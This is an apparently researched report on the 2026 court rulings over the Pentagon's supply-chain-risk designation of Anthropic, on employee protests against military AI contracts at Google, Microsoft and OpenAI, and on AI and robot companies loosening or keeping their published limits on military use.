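Henderson's reading seems better, because under the majority's reading a developer manipulates a model's function by training it to refuse harmful requests, and every serious developer trains its models this way. OpenAI, for example, says it has "full discretion" over the safeguards on its Pentagon system, so it could also deny the Pentagon a function by changing them. The law would still require the secretary to find that the risk justified exclusion, but courts defer heavily to such findings. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

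The majority's one good textual point is that Congress wrote "adversary" in 2010 and "any person" in 2018, presumably because it meant the later law to cover more people. But that doesn't mean the later law covers more kinds of conduct. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, adds that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own statements describe a different kind of threat.

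Contractors have noticed the breadth of the ruling. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, calls the precedent troubling and says it leaves contractors less certain what may count as a supply-chain risk. CCIA had supported Anthropic in court, so its criticism is unsurprising. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that companies may become more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. That would be odd, because the judges said speech had nothing to do with the exclusion.

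### How both rulings can stand

The two rulings don't conflict in how they interpret the statutes. Judge Lin applied the narrower 2010 law, section 3252, and the D.C. Circuit applied the broader 2018 law, which Congress assigned to that court alone. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under section 3252. For now, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on them, but it may not punish a contractor for using Claude elsewhere. Civilian agencies are under no valid order to avoid Claude.

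The findings on free speech are harder to reconcile, even though the courts reviewed different government acts. Judge Lin reviewed the two public directives and the section 3252 designation, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the section 4713 determination. But Hegseth made both designations on the same day, in the same dispute, and both courts analysed the same Michael memorandum. It seems unlikely that he wanted to silence Anthropic with one designation and was concerned only with a contract term in the other.

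In the California case, the government's lawyers said the Pentagon feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. Judge Lin took this as a concession that accepting the new term on February 27 would not have prevented the company's exclusion. If she was right, the refusal cannot have been the whole reason for the exclusion, contrary to what the D.C. Circuit found. Most likely the refusal and the public quarrel both mattered. Anthropic would probably have lost its contracts even if it had refused quietly, but the quarrel helps explain why officials chose a label that the company's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, described as typically reserved for companies from adversary countries.

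On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to have the same three judges or the full court rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and conflicts with the decision in California, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported that Leon Panetta, a former CIA director and defense secretary, supported the request, along with other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians.

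Full courts rarely grant such requests. But Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, cites three major cases since 2018 in which this court reversed rulings favouring the executive branch, and predicts that it will probably rehear this one. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on November 20.

On March 2, Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System*, called the designation "a show of force that will not stick". They were right about section 3252 but so far have been wrong about section 4713. Rozenshtein later filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

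### The fear of losing a tool in wartime

The government's case rests on the military's dependence on its supplier, and it is stronger than the language of the February posts suggests. Suppose the Pentagon builds its planning around Claude and then needs a newer version during a war. Anthropic could refuse to supply it, attach new conditions, or, for reasons its staff considered excellent, train it to be more cautious about targeting. Tests would catch a model that refused ordinary requests, but would be much less likely to catch one that gave slightly worse answers in rare situations. A commander who received such an answer could not tell whether it resulted from a principled change or a defect.

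The government's concern does not depend on Anthropic being dishonest. At the May hearing, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The concern was fair, because Anthropic had just refused its largest military customer on grounds of conscience. Judge Katsas said that even setting aside the harsh rhetoric and the supposed kill switch, the Pentagon was left with an "unpredictable" model.

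Anthropic answers that every advanced model carries these risks. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other system whose workings nobody fully understands, which left "trust" as the only difference between Anthropic and other suppliers. The Pentagon tests each version and decides when to install it. A company planning sabotage would have done better to sign the contract without objecting, but Anthropic had stated its limits openly, kept negotiating and offered to help with the move to another vendor.

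Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Dunbar told the appeals court the Pentagon could decline to buy Claude if it did not meet the Pentagon's needs. This is Anthropic's best point, because declining to buy gives the government nearly everything it needs without the supply-risk label. A military should not rely on a supplier it doesn't trust, even if its distrust is unreasonable.

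Contractors make Claude hard to exclude, because the Pentagon can stop buying it and still get it inside another company's product. The D.C. Circuit majority gave this problem considerable weight. Judge Lin gave it little, partly because Michael's memorandum never mentioned it and partly because ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded companies. The Pentagon could also ban Claude in its contracts for sensitive systems, which would take longer than issuing a single order but would not require calling an American company a security threat.

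Trope argues that the Pentagon had a coherent published strategy for acquiring the rights it needed in AI systems and abandoned it for threats and punishment. A customer can usually buy rights it wants badly enough, though perhaps not in this case, since Anthropic had refused on principle.

The list of counsel in the D.C. Circuit's opinion shows fifteen outside briefs for Anthropic and one for the government. Anthropic's supporters included former service secretaries and retired senior officers, who have no obvious interest in weakening the military. The brief for the government came from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute. Writing for the institute in August, he agreed with Judge Lin that invoking national security should not end judicial review, but argued that she had given too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a vendor reserves control over lawful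 uses.

### Replacing Claude

The chief information officer's March 5 order gave the Pentagon until September 1 to remove Claude from its systems. No public record confirms that it met the deadline. The military could not stop using Claude at once. Two defence officials told reporters that it was still using Claude to analyse intelligence as the war in Iran entered its third week, according to TribLive.

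Accounts also differ on what happened to the contracts. The Clearinghouse says the Pentagon cancelled them after the designation, but government lawyers told Judge Lin during the summer that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet ended. In October, Toh and Mullins still described reports that the military was struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. The Pentagon has probably removed it from many offices and is taking longest with the most important uses.

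The Pentagon had a much easier time finding companies willing to accept its term. OpenAI announced its agreement on the day of the break, Google accepted similar language in April, and xAI's Grok also supported operations in the war with Iran. Hegseth had correctly predicted in February that other vendors would agree. But he seems to have underestimated how long they would need to take over, because software that depends on one model's behaviour needs new testing, and often new prompts and tools, before it works with another.

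The government also kept using Anthropic's models. On April 7, a month after the designation, the company announced that it would make its new Mythos model available for defensive cybersecurity work. It briefed senior officials at several agencies and gave government partners access. Ten days later, Amodei and White House officials held talks that the company called "productive and constructive." According to news reports that Judge Lin cited, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos, and the White House budget office was preparing rules for other agencies to use it.

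The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, so if the reports are accurate, one arm of the department was adopting an Anthropic model while the department's lawyers argued that nobody could trust the company with the next version of Claude. A defender of the designation could reply that looking for software flaws is less dangerous than choosing targets, and that analysts can check a reported flaw before acting on it. That distinction is reasonable, but it supports sorting uses by risk, which the Pentagon told the court it shouldn't have to do.

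### Whether the ban held

Anthropic kept its ban and refused to sign the "all lawful uses" term, even though it gave up its largest military customer and risked losing billions of dollars in revenue. There is no public evidence that the military has used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in a fully autonomous weapon, but Anthropic could not have seen such use.

It is harder to name anything the ban prevented. The Pentagon said it had no interest in mass domestic surveillance, and no public document shows a plan to put Claude in charge of a weapon. Officials were fighting over who decides how Claude may be used, and they may never have had a particular use in mind. Anthropic's terms allowed the use that drew the most attention, which was proposing targets in Iran for officers to approve. The restrictions may well have stopped some contractor or analyst from trying a prohibited use,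 but nobody outside could know.

Anthropic's two bans did not stop the Pentagon from getting the permission it wanted, because Anthropic's competitors gave it. If the Pentagon later decides on one of the forbidden uses, it can turn to a model whose supplier has accepted an "any lawful use" term. The public would then have only the protection provided by the law and that supplier's own terms. OpenAI's terms became somewhat stricter in March, after critics compared the first version with the terms Anthropic had refused to give up. That change may turn out to be the most useful effect of Anthropic's refusal, though a modest one.

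The dispute has also made it riskier for suppliers to insist on restrictions. Before February 2026, a company that did so risked losing a sale. Unless the full D.C. Circuit or the Supreme Court decides otherwise, it now also risks an exclusion that extends to its business with other contractors, and that risk grows as the Pentagon comes to depend on its product. A company with firm limits would do better to settle them before the first deployment or to turn the work down.

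## Employee protest and abandoned contracts

Sometimes a company turns down military work because its employees object. The best-known case is Project Maven, a contract that Google did not renew in 2018 after thousands of its staff signed a petition. The Pentagon continued the project with other suppliers. Most later protests failed to stop the contracts they opposed, though OpenAI tightened its terms in 2026 under pressure from staff and others.

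### How staff can raise the cost of a contract

Employees can make a contract more expensive for the company, though they cannot veto it. People with rare skills can resign, and the company may take months to replace them. Others can delay the project by refusing to work on it. Staff can also embarrass the company in public, which may put off customers and recruits. If managers expect these costs to exceed the profit, they have a business reason to drop the contract even if they don't share the employees' objection.

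A threat to resign matters more from some people than from others. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent early 2026 trying to stop Google's classified deal with the Pentagon. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) explains that he thought Google would not care if a hundred ordinary research engineers quit, but that ten of the people leading its AI work might be enough because they were very hard to replace. He eventually concentrated on one of them, chief scientist Jeff Dean.

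Protest can also deter the customer. In March 2026 the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a military contract in 2018. Employees who want their company out of military work might count that as a success. The officials' reluctance reflects the same fear of losing a tool that the Pentagon later cited against Anthropic.

The government's argument that vendors do not answer to voters also applies to vendors' employees. A worker who resigns can fairly reply that she is only declining to do the work herself. Employees who sign a petition have a weaker reply, because they are also trying to decide the matter for colleagues who may be happy to do the work.

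### Project Maven

Google signed the Maven contract in September 2017. It let the Pentagon use Google's AI tools to analyse drone footage and was part of a push by Diane Greene, head of Google's cloud business, to sell more to the government, according to Fortune (2018). The work went through ECS Federal, a contractor in Virginia, an arrangement The Intercept (2018) called an attempt to conceal Google's role. Executives described Maven as only a $9 million contract, but the company expected it to grow to $250 million a year.

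The contract became public in March 2018. Employees petitioned Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel it and adopt a policy that Google would never "build warfare technology", Fortune (2018) reported. More than 3,000 had signed by April, and the total later passed 4,000, about 5% of the roughly 85,000 people then working for Google's parent company. About a dozen employees resigned. Robert Work, the former deputy defense secretary who had started Maven, conceded that the analysis might lead to a strike but said "it could easily save lives".

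On June 1 Greene told her staff that there would be "no follow-on to Maven" when the 18-month contract ended in March 2019. The petition had asked Google to cancel the contract, but Google let it expire instead. According to Lawfare, Google's algorithms supported Maven's work in Afghanistan until then, and the Maven team kept using them afterward with a different company maintaining them. That company stopped only because Apple bought it in early 2020 and ended the work.

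Accounts of who replaced Google differ. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says Palantir stepped in shortly after Google withdrew and has been the main industry partner since. Windows Central's *When Google abandoned a Pentagon project in 2018* describes contract records, found by the researcher Jack Poulson, that show Microsoft and Amazon also working on Maven. In *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, Poulson calls it "questionable" to say Palantir and the weapons maker Anduril took over from Google, because public records do not show what Amazon and Microsoft did later. Palantir had also begun work on a display platform for Maven in 2018, while Google was still under contract. The Pentagon therefore seems to have divided the work among several companies, some of which were already involved.

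Palantir's platform became the Maven Smart System, which later ran Claude during the war with Iran. The system draws on drone video, satellite images, social media and other sources. The Pentagon has certified Palantir as the only possible supplier, arguing that competing systems would need dozens or even hundreds of additional data connections. Press reports disagree about what a $13 billion figure for Maven measures. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* gives it as the size of the programme, while The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* gives it as Palantir's investment in the programme.

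The protest kept Google's newer models out of Maven for years. According to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), it also made the company wary of American defence projects in general. The protest did not prevent the use that the protesters objected to. It may have slowed the programme, but no public source measures by how much.

### Protests that did not stop a contract

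In February 2019 more than a hundred Microsoft employees asked the company to cancel a contract worth about $480 million to adapt its HoloLens headset for American soldiers. They said they had not agreed to develop weapons. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies elect to protect their freedom. In 2021 the Army agreed to buy headsets worth up to $22 billion. Soldiers who tested them complained of headaches and nausea, and in 2025 Anduril took over the programme. The headset's technical problems seem to have done more to end Microsoft's role than the employees' petition.

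A year later, in June 2020, a larger group of more than 1,600 employees asked Pichai to stop selling technology to the police, Fortune (2020) reported. They made up a little over 1% of Google's staff. Google refused and kept the police as customers.

In April 2024 Google employees held sit-ins at offices in New York and California against Project Nimbus, the company's cloud contract with the Israeli government. Google called the police and dismissed about 50 people, by the organisers' count. The company said those dismissed had disrupted the workplace, while the organisers said some had only been bystanders. TIME reported that nearly 200 Google DeepMind workers signed a letter that year asking Google to drop its contracts with military organisations. Google kept the Nimbus contract, which apparently gave it no right to stop the service, so even managers who agreed with the protesters could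 have offered them little.

A protest may influence a company even if the company dismisses the protesters. Microsoft dismissed four employees in August 2025 after protests over its work with Israel. A month later, it cut off some services to Unit 8200 in response to the Guardian's reporting. The staff campaign may have made managers take the reporting more seriously, but no public evidence shows how much it influenced the decision.

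### Google's drone contest and classified contract

On February 11, 2026, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build technology for controlling swarms of autonomous drones by voice. Its proposal, submitted a few weeks earlier, had been among the successful ones. Records that reporters saw for Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) show that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Officially, Google cited a lack of "resourcing", and a spokesperson said that it wanted to focus on projects where its models were most effective, according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*.

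xAI, Palantir and OpenAI were still in the Pentagon's drone swarm contest. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also submitted a proposal, even though it was then refusing to allow the use of Claude in lethal autonomous warfare.

Meanwhile Google was negotiating to put its Gemini models on classified networks. Turner wrote a petition to Dean, and about 250 people in Google's AI and research divisions signed it within a day or two. He also drafted a 25-page proposal for a body that would review contracts. Google's cloud division would have had two of its seven seats. The body could have delayed a deal by at most ten days, and any decision to override it would have appeared in an annual report to AI staff. On April 1 he sent the proposal to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who told him to have two senior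 policy staff evaluate it. Turner says they never gave him an assessment, though he allows there may have been a legitimate reason he didn't know about.

On April 27 more than 600 Google employees, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Pichai to refuse all classified work. About a third of the signatories stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation, The Next Web reported. Google could not monitor a classified network, so the signatories thought a promise about particular uses would be worth little. The organisers said that Google had proposed contract terms against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon had pressed for "all lawful uses", according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026).

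Google signed the deal the same day, with an "any lawful use" term, and the news broke within a day of the letter. The letter probably came too late to change terms that the two sides had been negotiating for weeks. Turner learned of the deal from a group chat at 11:45 p.m. and says Google never announced it internally. According to Nolan, a DeepMind researcher said a week later that the letter had about a thousand signatures but some colleagues still hadn't heard of it.

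The April letter also cannot have caused the drone decision, which Google had made 75 days earlier. Older protests may have contributed, since Google adopted its AI principles after Maven. Turner takes the exit as evidence that Google's ethics review can sometimes stop a project, but he points out that reviewers can weigh harms and benefits only if they know what a product is for. The same reviewers would have had much less to judge in a general model that the Pentagon may use for anything lawful, because it lacks a drone swarm's fairly obvious purpose.

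### Resignations and the court brief

Several people have left Google over its military work since April. Turner left on June 9. *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026) reports that René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security, called his decision to leave "unavoidable". The AI researcher Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had worked on electricity grids, resigned from DeepMind in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Liguori had already stopped working for a time in April, the day after the deal became public, using sick leave and holiday.

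All of these people left after Google had signed, so their departures could only affect later decisions. A resignation can change a contract only if managers believe beforehand that it will happen. Turner wanted Dean to threaten to resign, because Dean had pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner guesses that Dean never did, since the contract gave the objectors nothing binding. That is plausible, but Dean could also have made the threat privately and failed. Dean left Google by early August, with no public sign that the Pentagon deal was the reason. Nobody outside the company knows whether one irreplaceable person could have stopped the deal.

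Workers in Britain have tried to gain some influence before the next contract. In May, DeepMind's UK staff began a campaign for what would be the first union at a leading AI developer (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). Liguori had said that her contract in principle barred her from criticising Google for the rest of her life, and Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, credits her with helping to force Google to reverse its policy of gagging former staff.

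Employees of Google and OpenAI also supported Anthropic in its lawsuits. On March 13 they filed a brief in the Washington appeals court "in Their Personal Capacities", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. They argued, as Turner summarises it, that Anthropic's technical and policy concerns were legitimate even though they worked for its competitors. Dean signed the brief. It did not win the case, but it may have affected Google's negotiations with the Pentagon. A former official told the New York Times that it had added to some officials' worries that Google might back out again. Still, the Pentagon signed with Google about six weeks after the filing.

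### The reaction at OpenAI

In February, before OpenAI signed its Pentagon contract, about 100 of its employees and about 800 people from Google signed a letter supporting Anthropic's refusal. OpenAI announced the contract on February 27 anyway. Many users then moved from ChatGPT to Claude, which rose to the top of Apple's App Store. On March 2 OpenAI announced stricter wording on surveillance, and Altman called the original deal "sloppy and opportunistic".

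Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned several days after that. She objected that the company had announced the deal "without the guardrails defined" and called this "a governance concern first and foremost", according to Futurism. OpenAI replied that the agreement offered "a workable path for responsible national security uses of AI", Michigan Public (2026) reported. Her resignation came too late to have caused the new wording. Other employees may have contributed to it, as may the customers who left and the lawyers who publicly criticised the text.

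| Case | Demand | Share of staff | Company's response | Did the military get the capability elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Maven, 2018 | Cancel the contract and never build warfare technology | Over 4,000, about 5% | Finished the contract but did not renew it | Yes, at first with Google's own algorithms |
| Microsoft, headset, 2019 | Cancel the contract | Over 100, about 0.1% | Refused | No need; Microsoft kept supplying it |
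| Google, Nimbus, 2024 | End the contract with Israel | About 50 dismissed, under 0.1%; more took part or signed letters | Kept the contract | No need; Google kept supplying it |
| Google, drone swarms, 2026 | No public demand | Not applicable | Withdrew after an ethics review | Rivals stayed in the contest |
| OpenAI, Pentagon, 2026 | Refuse the terms that Anthropic refused | About 100; share unclear | Signed, then tightened the terms | No need; OpenAI supplied it |
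| Google, classified work, 2026 | Refuse all classified work | Over 600, about 0.3%; later about 1,000 | Signed the same day | No need; Google supplied it, as did rivals |

The percentages are rough because they use each company's total workforce, including many people who have nothing to do with AI. Google's 2026 total, more than 180,000, comes from the news post *600 Google Employees, Including Senior Leaders, Demand Pentagon AI Block*.

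### Why staff influence may have weakened

The most common explanation is the labour market. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened employees, and that companies now think AI may replace engineers. In a BBC interview quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026), a DeepMind employee said that people at the start of their careers could replace those who leave. This explanation probably holds for most staff, but Microsoft and Google refused the protesters of 2019 and 2020 before the large layoffs began. It also doesn't apply to the best-known researchers. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reported that Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic within days of each other in June 2026. Google had earlier paid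 more than $2 billion in a deal to bring back Shazeer and part of his team. Such researchers could still put a lot of pressure on an employer, but few seem to have done so over a military contract.

Fear of dismissal probably matters as well. Laura Nolan said that after Maven, Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. The anonymous signatures of 2026 also suggest fear. But some of the strongest objectors have left the company, and some of those who remain may have come to support military work, so fewer signatures don't necessarily mean that more employees are afraid.

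The growth in the money at stake explains less about Google's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon than it seems to. The Pentagon's 2026 budget included $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy, and its 2027 request included $54.6 billion for a single autonomous-warfare group. But the agreement was worth at most $200 million in total, which is little to a company of Google's size, and in 2018 Google gave up a programme that it expected to bring in $250 million a year. If Google signed the 2025 agreement for money, it was probably for the prospect of later contracts.

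Politics seems to explain more of what happened in 2026. Nobody punished Google for leaving Maven, but by 2026 it had just seen the government try to shut Anthropic out of federal work. OpenAI and xAI had also accepted the Pentagon's term, so Google would have been almost alone in refusing. If the organisers are right that Google first proposed limits of its own, it wanted some restrictions but not enough to risk the same treatment. But fear of this administration cannot explain Google's earlier decisions. Under a different president, it won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract in 2022 and kept Nimbus through the protests of 2024. Google's managers already wanted to do more defence work by the time the Pentagon put pressure on the company.

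The contracts also differed. Maven was small and due to expire, so Google could satisfy its staff by waiting nine months. The Microsoft and Nimbus protesters wanted their companies to leave large agreements that had years left. That difference alone might explain much of the contrast, even if employees were just as powerful in 2024 as in 2018.

Six cases at three companies are too few to show which explanation is right, especially since several conditions changed at once. The sample is also skewed, because reporters tend to hear about a protest when it is large or when it fails and people resign. They rarely hear about a manager who decides not to bid because the staff would object, though employees may have the most influence over such decisions. Google's exit from the drone contest stayed out of the news for more than two months and became known only because someone showed reporters internal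 records. Companies may have quietly declined other contracts, and some protests surely ended before anyone wrote about them.

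## Changes to published company principles

On June 7, 2018, six days after telling its staff that it would not renew the Maven contract, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue. The list lasted less than seven years. OpenAI and Anthropic have also loosened published limits on military use, and no one outside either company had a right to stop them. A 2022 pledge by six robot makers has not changed, but armies have put weapons on one signatory's robots.

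### Google's list of 2018

Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help injure them. It also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" and technologies that were likely to cause overall harm or whose purpose went against international law and human rights. The company called its principles "concrete standards" that would govern its business decisions.

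Google said in the same text that it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment and search and rescue, so this was not a ban on all military work. Diane Greene, then head of its cloud business, told customers that the company would not pursue "certain types of government contracts" but would do everything it could within the guidelines to support the military (Greene (2018), in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*).

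The list seems to have influenced at least one large decision. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also said it lacked some of the required government certifications, so the principles may not have been decisive.

Google removed the list on February 4, 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the new text relied instead on "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms". Google's blog post announcing the revision, *Responsible AI*, presented three "core tenets": bold innovation, responsible development, and collaborative progress. It did not mention the removal.

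Google kept softer versions of two of the four items on its 2018 list. It still promises to stay consistent with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", and to weigh whether benefits "substantially outweigh" risks, a phrase carried over from 2018. It dropped the specific limits on weapons and surveillance entirely. A Google reviewer could once reject a weapon because weapons were on the list, but now has to argue that its harms are too great. Google's withdrawal from the drone swarm contest a year later suggests that this argument can still succeed.

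It is less clear that Google had to delete the list to sign its 2026 contract for classified work. The principal purpose of a general model like Gemini isn't to injure anyone, so Google could have argued that supplying it to the Pentagon was consistent with the 2018 wording. Deleting the list removed the need for this argument. It would have been harder to make if the Pentagon had built Gemini into a targeting system, because the 2018 wording also covered a technology's "implementation".

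### OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare"

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, and named "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The company then rewrote the page without announcing the change. The new version told users not to "harm yourself or others" and gave developing or using weapons as an example, but omitted "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) revealed the change two days later.

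OpenAI said it had wanted a clearer document with principles that were easy to remember. A spokesperson declined to say whether the new rule on harm covered all military use. He later added that the company wanted to pursue some "national security use cases that align with our mission", including cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The wish to pursue national security work is the more convincing explanation, since the ban on "military and warfare" was already easy to understand.

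Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems, told The Intercept that OpenAI's new policy emphasised "flexibility and compliance with the law" over a plain prohibition. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, thought the change left room to support military operations as long as the work did not directly involve developing weapons. She called that distinction "disingenuous" because command systems are part of how a weapon works. Two years after the policy change, OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon allowed "all lawful purposes".

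OpenAI's old ban may not have kept its models from the military even while it was in effect. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* relays a Wired report, based on unnamed sources, that the Pentagon experimented with the models through Microsoft as early as 2023. If Microsoft's own terms governed that service, the Pentagon had never agreed to OpenAI's policy and did not breach it. OpenAI would not say in 2023 whether it would enforce the ban.

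After the change, OpenAI moved in steps from administrative work towards combat work. FedScoop described a limited partnership with the Air Force Research Laboratory, apparently in late 2024, as OpenAI's first ChatGPT Enterprise deal within the Pentagon. The laboratory wanted to reduce paperwork and help with basic coding. In December 2024 OpenAI joined the weapons maker Anduril on a drone-defense project, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) reported. Six months later it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, covering office functions and "frontline warfighting operations", according to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025). The classified contract followed in February 2026.

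### Anthropic's exceptions

Anthropic kept its general usage policy but made exceptions to it. In June 2024 it said that selected government agencies could use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis, but that its bans on designing or using weapons and on malicious cyber operations would remain. That November it partnered with Palantir to supply Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies. By January 2026 the Pentagon's version of the policy also allowed offensive cyber operations. In the talks over GenAI.mil, Anthropic agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions, but it and the Pentagon never signed that agreement, so it is unclear whether that concession took effect.

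Anthropic loosened its terms for about two years before refusing, in February 2026, to loosen its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its record is therefore more mixed than the refusal alone suggests.

The weapons ban may also be temporary. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes Anthropic as describing its usage policy as covering "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". If Claude became reliable enough to choose targets, Anthropic could drop the ban without contradicting that description. The surveillance ban is different because a more capable model would make mass surveillance easier and increase the danger Anthropic described.

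| | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic | Six robot makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | June 7, 2018 | By 2023; exact date unclear | By 2023; exact date unclear | October 6, 2022 |
| Changed | February 4, 2025 | January 10, 2024 | From June 2024 | Text unchanged |
| Years in force | 6.7 | Unclear | Unclear | About 4 so far |
| What was removed | List of applications it would not pursue | "Military and warfare" | Limits on intelligence work, then on offensive cyber operations, for selected users | Nothing |
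| How it was announced | Blog post that did not mention the list | Not announced; a journalist noticed | Public notice of the first exceptions; later terms emerged in court | Not applicable |
| First known defence contract afterwards | Pentagon AI agreement worth up to $200 million, July 2025 | Air Force Research Laboratory, late 2024 | Supply through Palantir, November 2024 | Not applicable |

The last row does not show that each change made the contract possible. Google already had a share of a Pentagon cloud contract while its list was in effect, and OpenAI was planning its work with DARPA before news outlets reported its rewrite.

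### The companies' reasons

All these changes began between January 2024 and February 2025. Meta made its exception for American national security users in November 2024. The Pentagon did not order its officials to demand "any lawful use" terms until January 2026, so that demand cannot explain why the companies started to loosen their rules.

Google's two main stated reasons were that AI had become a general-purpose technology, as pervasive as mobile phones, and that there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". It argued that democracies should lead in that competition and that companies that share their values should help support national security. OpenAI made a similar case in 2026, saying the American military "absolutely needs strong AI models" because potential adversaries were adding AI to their own systems. It said it had earlier held back from classified work because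 its safeguards weren't ready.

The argument about rivals has some force. If China's military uses capable models whatever American companies do, their refusal to allow military use weakens only their own side. Researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on Llama by June 2024. Better models also matter, because the Pentagon lost little from a ban on military use when chatbots could barely summarise a document reliably, and would lose much more now.

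Rivalry with China predated 2025, and it explains only part of what Google removed. Google's reasons support working for democratic armies, but they do little to justify dropping its limit on surveillance that violates international norms, since a company can help a democracy defend itself without building such surveillance.

Critics think the companies changed their principles mainly for commercial reasons. Palazzolo's *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* describes the OpenAI change as a way into "the lucrative market of defense tech". The timing fits this view, since each company took on defence work within a year of loosening its rules. The sums were small for companies of this size, however, so they were probably attracted more by access to later contracts than by the first payments. Competition seems to have mattered too, because once OpenAI had dropped its ban, every other developer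 that kept one was leaving customers to a rival.

The two explanations are compatible, and outsiders have no good way to measure how much each contributed. A manager may sincerely believe that democracies need strong AI and also notice that the belief is profitable. A useful test is whether a company ever accepts a large loss to keep a limit it has published, as Anthropic did in 2026 for two limits.

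### The robot makers' pledge

None of the six robot makers that published an open letter against weaponising robots in October 2022 is known to have withdrawn its pledge. Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree Robotics promised not to weaponise their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software behind them, and not to help others do so. They also promised to review customers' intended applications "when possible". The full letter, ANYbotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, says they did not object to "existing technologies" that governments use to defend themselves.

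The robot makers' motive was partly commercial, but here commercial interest favoured a ban. Robert Playter, then chief executive of Boston Dynamics, was worried about people who had attached makeshift weapons to robots they had bought. He said the public needed to know it could trust the technology, according to Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022). A company that hopes to sell robots for factories and homes loses trust when people see one carrying a rifle. AI developers have less of this problem because the public can't see a language model at work in a military office.

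Boston Dynamics has put the promise into its contracts. Its *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2025) prohibit using Spot, its four-legged robot, to harm or intimidate anyone, or "as a weapon, or to enable any weapon". A buyer who does so voids the warranty, which would do little to deter an army. The company still works with police and military customers on tasks such as inspecting unexploded bombs, according to its *An Ethical Approach to Mobile Robots in Our Communities*.

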